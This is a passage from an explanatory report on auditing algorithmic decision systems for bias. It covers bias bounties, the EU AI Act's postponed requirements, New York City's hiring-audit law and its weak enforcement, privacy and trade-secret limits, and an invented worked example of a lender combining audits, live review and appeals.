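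Small groups get much weaker protection. The program guarantees that a repaired group will never do worse than its best earlier result by more than ε/μ. For a group that makes up 5% of the population (μ = 0.05), with ε at one percentage point, the permitted loss is 20 percentage points. Reducing ε lowers this limit, but the amount of held-out data needed grows with 1/ε³. With ε at one percentage point, 1,000 submissions and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 1.3 billion held-out records. That figure covers the worst case. The researchers' experiments used roughly 4,000 to 39,000 held-out records, but without as strong a guarantee. Payment in proportion to μΔ also favours large groups, as Twitter's scoring did.

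The method aims for a model that nobody can improve for any group, rather than for equal error rates, so one group may still have far more errors than another. Globus-Harris and colleagues add that it can't help people who are missing from the data or supply facts the developer never collected. The method also leaves the developer's choice of target unchanged. In the hospital case, a participant who predicted Black patients' costs more accurately would have won a prize without addressing those patients' unmet needs. A lender might be unable to use a patch for a racial group, because the patch would assign applicants to different models by race.

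In 2022 the researchers tried a simplified version with 83 students in 36 teams, using US census data. The most successful teams combined their own ideas about which groups to examine with automatic searches, and did better than teams that relied on software alone. One of these teams reduced the overall error from 28.0% to 16.7% with 15 patches. The first two, separate models for men and for women, brought it down to 17.0%. The other 13 covered narrower groups, such as estate agents and office clerks, and together removed only 0.3 percentage points. Some of that may have been luck, because the trial left out the safeguard against overusing the held-out data and showed students their results on it after every attempt.

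## How much scrutiny is required, and how to divide it

Companies that hold bias bounties or open their models to researchers do so by choice. Few laws require anyone to inspect an AI system for unfairness, and the most demanding ones, in Europe, have not yet taken effect.

### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act places its main requirements on "high-risk" systems, which the European Commission expected to make up 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market, as Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). These are either stand-alone systems for sensitive uses, which include employment, education and credit assessment according to the National Law Review, or AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

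The requirements were due to start in August 2026. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone group and 2 August 2028 for the products, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A bank that launches a credit model in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting these requirements.

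When they do apply, developers will have to examine their data and some of their design choices. As currently worded, the European Commission's *Article 10* requires training and test data to be "sufficiently representative" of the people the system is meant for and, as far as possible, free of errors. The developer must look for biases likely to lead to discrimination and take steps against them. It must also consider where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, and what assumptions it has made about what the data measure. The duty to consider assumptions is the most useful, because it would have obliged the makers of the hospital algorithm to defend using cost as a measure of medical need.

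The Act doesn't say how equal the results have to be. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, criticise it for naming no measure of fairness. They cite the 2021 draft, but Laux and Ruschemeier find that the final law also gives no specific guidance on what kind or degree of unequal treatment is unacceptable.

Technical standards may fill part of the gap. European standards bodies have drafted one on managing bias, prEN 18283. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that once the EU lists such standards in its Official Journal, a company that follows them will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. Following a draft doesn't give a company this protection. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that standards will settle all the difficult questions about values, and the choice between equal error rates and equal selection rates is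 one of those questions.

Most developers will check their own compliance. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, only biometric systems in the stand-alone group may need an outside assessor, so lenders and makers of hiring tools won't need one. Regulators can investigate later, and *Article 74* gives them full access to the documentation and the training and test data. They can see source code only if they need it to judge compliance and have found that tests and documents aren't enough.

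That order suits learned models, whose code reveals little without the data. It would have worked badly for New York's DNA software. The published method gave no sign of the hidden function, so a regulator would have had no obvious grounds to ask for the code.

The European Commission's *Article 14* covers live review. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them, stop them, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on them too much. The article doesn't require anyone to measure whether overrides make decisions fairer.

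### Publishing a description of the data

Another part of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. This requirement has covered new models since August 2025 and will cover older ones from August 2027. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a description of their training datasets, including their sources, their approximate size, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted work.

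These summaries help show where the data came from, but nobody can use a summary to draw a sample of the data or correct its labels by hand. The laws also concern models that generate text or images or can do many different tasks, so they wouldn't have covered the hospital's risk score or Rotterdam's fraud model, each of which made one narrow prediction.

Voluntary disclosure has not made up for this. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues score AI developers out of 100 for openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The 2025 edition added companies and new questions, including some on how developers acquire data, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean the same companies became more secretive.

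### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took the opposite approach and regulated outputs. Since July 2023, employers there may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year and they have published a summary. The audit must report selection ratios by sex and by race. For a tool that gives scores, it must compare the share of each group that scores above the median. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

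The law doesn't treat any audit result as a failure. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking others.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for the published summaries. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, and such software often scores candidates. The city kept no public list that the researchers knew of, and some employers replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, so nobody could compare the two.

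A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. *Null Compliance* (2024), which is named for this problem, collected 13 audit reports. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 ratios in those reports were above 0.80.

Those ratios are less reassuring than they look, partly because many applicants don't state their race. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 applicants known to be White and 90 of 200 known to be Black, a ratio of 0.90. It also selects 60 of another 200 applicants who gave no answer. If 100 of those 200 were White, with 40 selected, and 100 were Black, with 20 selected, the true selection rates are 48% and 36.7%. The ratio is then 0.76, which breaches the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing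 data could often hide such a breach.

The median is also a poor test for an employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same centre, but one group's scores are 30% less spread out, perhaps because the tool has less evidence about its members. Half of each group scores above the median, so the published ratio is 1.00. But a cut-off that admits 10% of the first group to interview admits only about 3.4% of the second, so the ratio of interview rates is 0.34.

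Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective", citing badly handled complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's summary, reports that the city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. It also reports that the city received two complaints in two years and that only three of the state's 12 test calls reached the right office. The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

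### Outside auditors by the end of the year

The newest American commitments are voluntary. In September 2026 leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for all AI). Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply. Companies can meet both deadlines without examining training data or comparing results between groups.

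| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Training data | Outputs compared by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, with some design choices | Test data only, with no required result |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 | No | No |
| EU summary of training content | In force for newer general-purpose models | Published summary | No |
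| California AB 2013 | In force | Published description | No |
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force, weakly enforced | No | Yes, with no required result |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Not specified | Not specified |

Nothing in this table binds a US employer outside New York City that uses a narrow scoring model, though ordinary discrimination law still applies.

### Data first or outcomes first

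Because the rules require so little, most organisations have to decide for themselves how much to inspect. Galdon Clavell and colleagues would start by comparing the training data with the population the data came from. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by auditors who have published reports under New York's law, treats governance and risk assessment as prerequisites for a rigorous comparison of selection rates. An auditor who doesn't know what a tool is for or whom it might hurt can calculate a ratio but won't know whether it is the right one.

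The argument against starting with the data is that they don't fully determine how a model behaves. In the subliminal learning experiments, for example, the training settings largely determined whether a trait passed from one model to another. Applicants experience the model's decisions, so an organisation that can run only one check might reasonably measure those decisions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes querying the model the minimum for this reason.

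Supporters of inspecting the data and design can reply that an output test covers only the comparisons somebody thought to make. The hospital algorithm, for example, passed two reasonable comparisons.

Much of this disagreement disappears once the time and money each check takes are considered separately. Asking a developer to justify the target takes a few conversations, and the auditor can use the answer to decide which outcomes to compare, so it makes sense to ask first. Labelling thousands of records by hand is expensive. If the model is small and cheap to retrain, the labelling can wait until an output test finds a gap. For a large model, it should be done before training, because repairing the data afterwards means paying to train the model again.

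Judging by outcomes can also be hard on the people who were harmed. In several areas of US discrimination law, a claimant usually has to prove that a fairer model exists that works about as well. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* observes that this seems to require training a rival model. The paper uses scaling laws, which predict a large model's performance from the results of smaller ones. A claimant would still need suitable data and a statistician, which few rejected applicants have.

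### Relying on correction in use

Some researchers put more trust in the people who make the decisions. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova argued for keeping them involved after finding that child-abuse hotline workers often did not follow faulty scores. Article 14 of the EU AI Act rests on a similar hope that people will catch a system's errors.

Laux and Ruschemeier give two reasons to doubt it. The Act makes the developer responsible for enabling reviewers to stay aware of over-reliance, but the organisation that uses the system causes part of the problem. A developer can put a warning on the screen but can't control how many files a loan officer must clear each week. Over-reliance is also hard to prove, because a regulator would have to know the right decision, and nobody knows that for a refused loan.

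They suggest that the technical standards should refer to current research on over-reliance. That would be better than a duty of awareness alone, since an explicit warning made no detectable difference in the Commission's own experiment. Requiring organisations to record what the system recommended and what the reviewer decided, and to compare the two for each group, would be better still. A regulator could then detect reviewers who widen a gap between groups, even if it did not know the right answer in any single case.

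New York received two complaints in two years, but most of the test calls were misrouted, so the low number is weak evidence that the tools work well. An agency that waits for complaints will look mainly at the tools whose faults are easiest to notice.

### Audits that nobody has to act on

Ragnedda and Ruiu doubt that better measurement will achieve much unless somebody can force a change. They want regulators to approve auditors, make them disclose their financial ties, and order a new assessment after a serious incident or a major change to the system. People affected by a system should have a say in its objective before it is used, and a practical way to get its decisions corrected afterwards.

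They anticipate the objection that auditors should assess systems and leave policy to others. They agree that auditors shouldn't replace legislators or courts, but argue that the choice of objective is already a policy choice, so an audit should make clear who made it. In the hospital's case, the auditor reports that the hospital chose to rank patients by cost, and someone with public authority decides whether that is acceptable.

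If a bad result can stop a product, companies have more reason to deceive auditors, and a false alarm does more damage. False alarms are also likely when an auditor tests many groups. To limit them, a regulator could treat a first failure as grounds for a second test on new data, and order a repair only if the same gap between groups appears again.

Audits with no formal power sometimes lead to change. Twitter cut back on automatic cropping after users experimented with it, and Rotterdam paused its fraud model after auditors warned of biased results. But both faced public criticism, unlike a hiring vendor whose audit is posted on an obscure web page.

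### Cost, privacy and secrecy

Companies give three main reasons for limiting audits, and each has some merit. The first is cost, which the EU cited when it postponed its requirements. Teodorescu and colleagues, who propose that companies audit themselves every year and post the results on a public platform, worry about the amount of computing this would take. They calculate that seven protected characteristics would require 5,040 scores, but that is the number of ways to put seven things in order (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and order doesn't matter here. Seven characteristics can be combined in 2⁷ − 1, or 127, ways. If each divides people into two groups, there are 3⁷ − 1, or 2,186, groups and subgroups, which an ordinary computer can score quickly. The main expense is finding enough people in the smallest groups and paying someone to investigate the gaps.

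Privacy is a harder problem, because nobody can compare ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to them, and EU law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. The July amendments added Article 4a, which lets companies use this data to detect and correct bias when no other method would work. The article covers organisations that use high-risk systems as well as those that build them, and extends to other AI systems where bias could lead to discrimination. It doesn't require the organisations it newly covers to look for bias.

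A company must first establish that artificial or anonymised data wouldn't be good enough. Zaccour and colleagues' simulations should help it show this, since the artificial records hid most or all of the gap between groups. Other conditions could hinder an auditor. The company can't let other parties see the sensitive data, which seems to rule out handing the records to an outside auditor. It must also delete them once it has corrected the bias, so it should retest before declaring the bias corrected. Sharing noisy totals for each group might satisfy both the auditor and the privacy rules, though no regulator appears to have confirmed this.

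Trade secrets are the weakest of the three reasons when a regulator does the inspecting. The AI Act binds regulators to confidentiality and lets them examine data remotely, so the files can stay on the company's computers. Public bodies that enforce equality law can request the documents through those regulators. Ragnedda and Ruiu suggest putting genuine secrets in a confidential annex and publishing a summary of the rest. They also want public authorities that buy a system to require access for independent testers in the contract. None of these arrangements gives journalists or academics access, so they will still depend on leaks, output tests and the occasional company that agrees to let them in.

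### Dividing the effort: an invented comparison

Suppose a lender is about to adopt a rule that would wrongly reject 1,000 people a year. All figures in this example are invented. The lender could look for the fault in three ways.

| Check, used alone | How well it works | Wrong rejections prevented or corrected | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit before launch | 60% chance of finding and fixing the rule | 600 on average | Before anyone applies |
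| Live review | Overturns 20% of wrong rejections | 200 | Before the applicant gets an answer |
| Appeals | Succeed for 5% of those wrongly rejected | 50 | After the harm |

The three figures add up to 850, but using all three checks would leave more than 150 people wrongly rejected, because the checks would help some of the same people. If the checks fail independently, the audit leaves 400 people wrongly rejected on average, review reduces that to 320, and appeals correct another 16, leaving 304 (1,000 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.95).

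That average combines two very different outcomes. Either the audit succeeds and nobody is wrongly rejected, or it fails and 760 people are, with probably as many again the next year. Live review has a smaller but steadier effect, which is a reason to keep some of it even when an audit prevents more harm per hour of work.

The checks probably won't fail independently either. An auditor and a loan officer who work from the same documents may accept the same mistaken assumption, and a fault that doesn't show in single files is hard for reviewers and applicants alike to notice. Suppose the lender's fault is equally likely to be one of two kinds:

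| | Visible in single files | Visible only across many files |
|---|---|---|
| Audit finds and fixes it | 90% | 30% |
| Review overturns the rejection | 35% | 5% |
| Appeal succeeds | 9% | 1% |
| People still wrongly rejected | 59 | 658 |

Each check is as good on average as before, but together they now leave about 359 people instead of 304. If review and appeals worked only on faults that the audit would have caught anyway, 400 people would remain, the same as with the audit alone, compared with 175 if they worked only on faults that the audit missed. The lender should therefore choose checks with different weaknesses. A second reviewer reading the same files would help less than an analyst who compares approval rates across groups every month.

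The lender's size also matters. Suppose it refuses 8,000 applicants a year, including the 1,000 wrongly refused. An audit takes 500 hours, and reviewing each refusal for 15 minutes takes 2,000 hours a year. The audit then takes about 50 minutes of work for each wrong rejection it prevents, and review takes 10 hours. For a lender a hundredth of the size, review still takes 10 hours per wrong rejection prevented, but the audit takes 83 because it still requires 500 hours and prevents only six. The two take the same amount of work per wrong rejection prevented when the rule would wrongly reject about 83 people in a year, or about 28 a year if the lender keeps the model for three years.

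Small lenders often buy their models, so the vendor could do one audit for all its customers. Each customer would still need to check its own results, because a tool can pass when all customers' results are combined but fail for some of them, as the pymetrics data showed for employers.

Higher stakes justify spending more hours on each case. Once the large lender has audited its rule, live review prevents only 80 more wrong rejections on average, and each one prevented takes 25 hours of review. That much time would be far too much for a badly cropped photograph, but might be reasonable for a family facing a fraud investigation.

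The lender also has to consider how much of the harm from a mistake an appeal can repair. Someone who wins an appeal gets the loan, but may already have lost the house they wanted to buy, and a welfare recipient can't undo a home visit by investigators. If mistakes are easy to reverse, a developer can launch on a small scale, monitor the results for each group and correct the system as it goes. Otherwise, most of the auditing should happen before launch. Given Amsterdam's experience with live applications, it should include a silent trial, in which the model makes recommendations on new cases but nobody acts on them.
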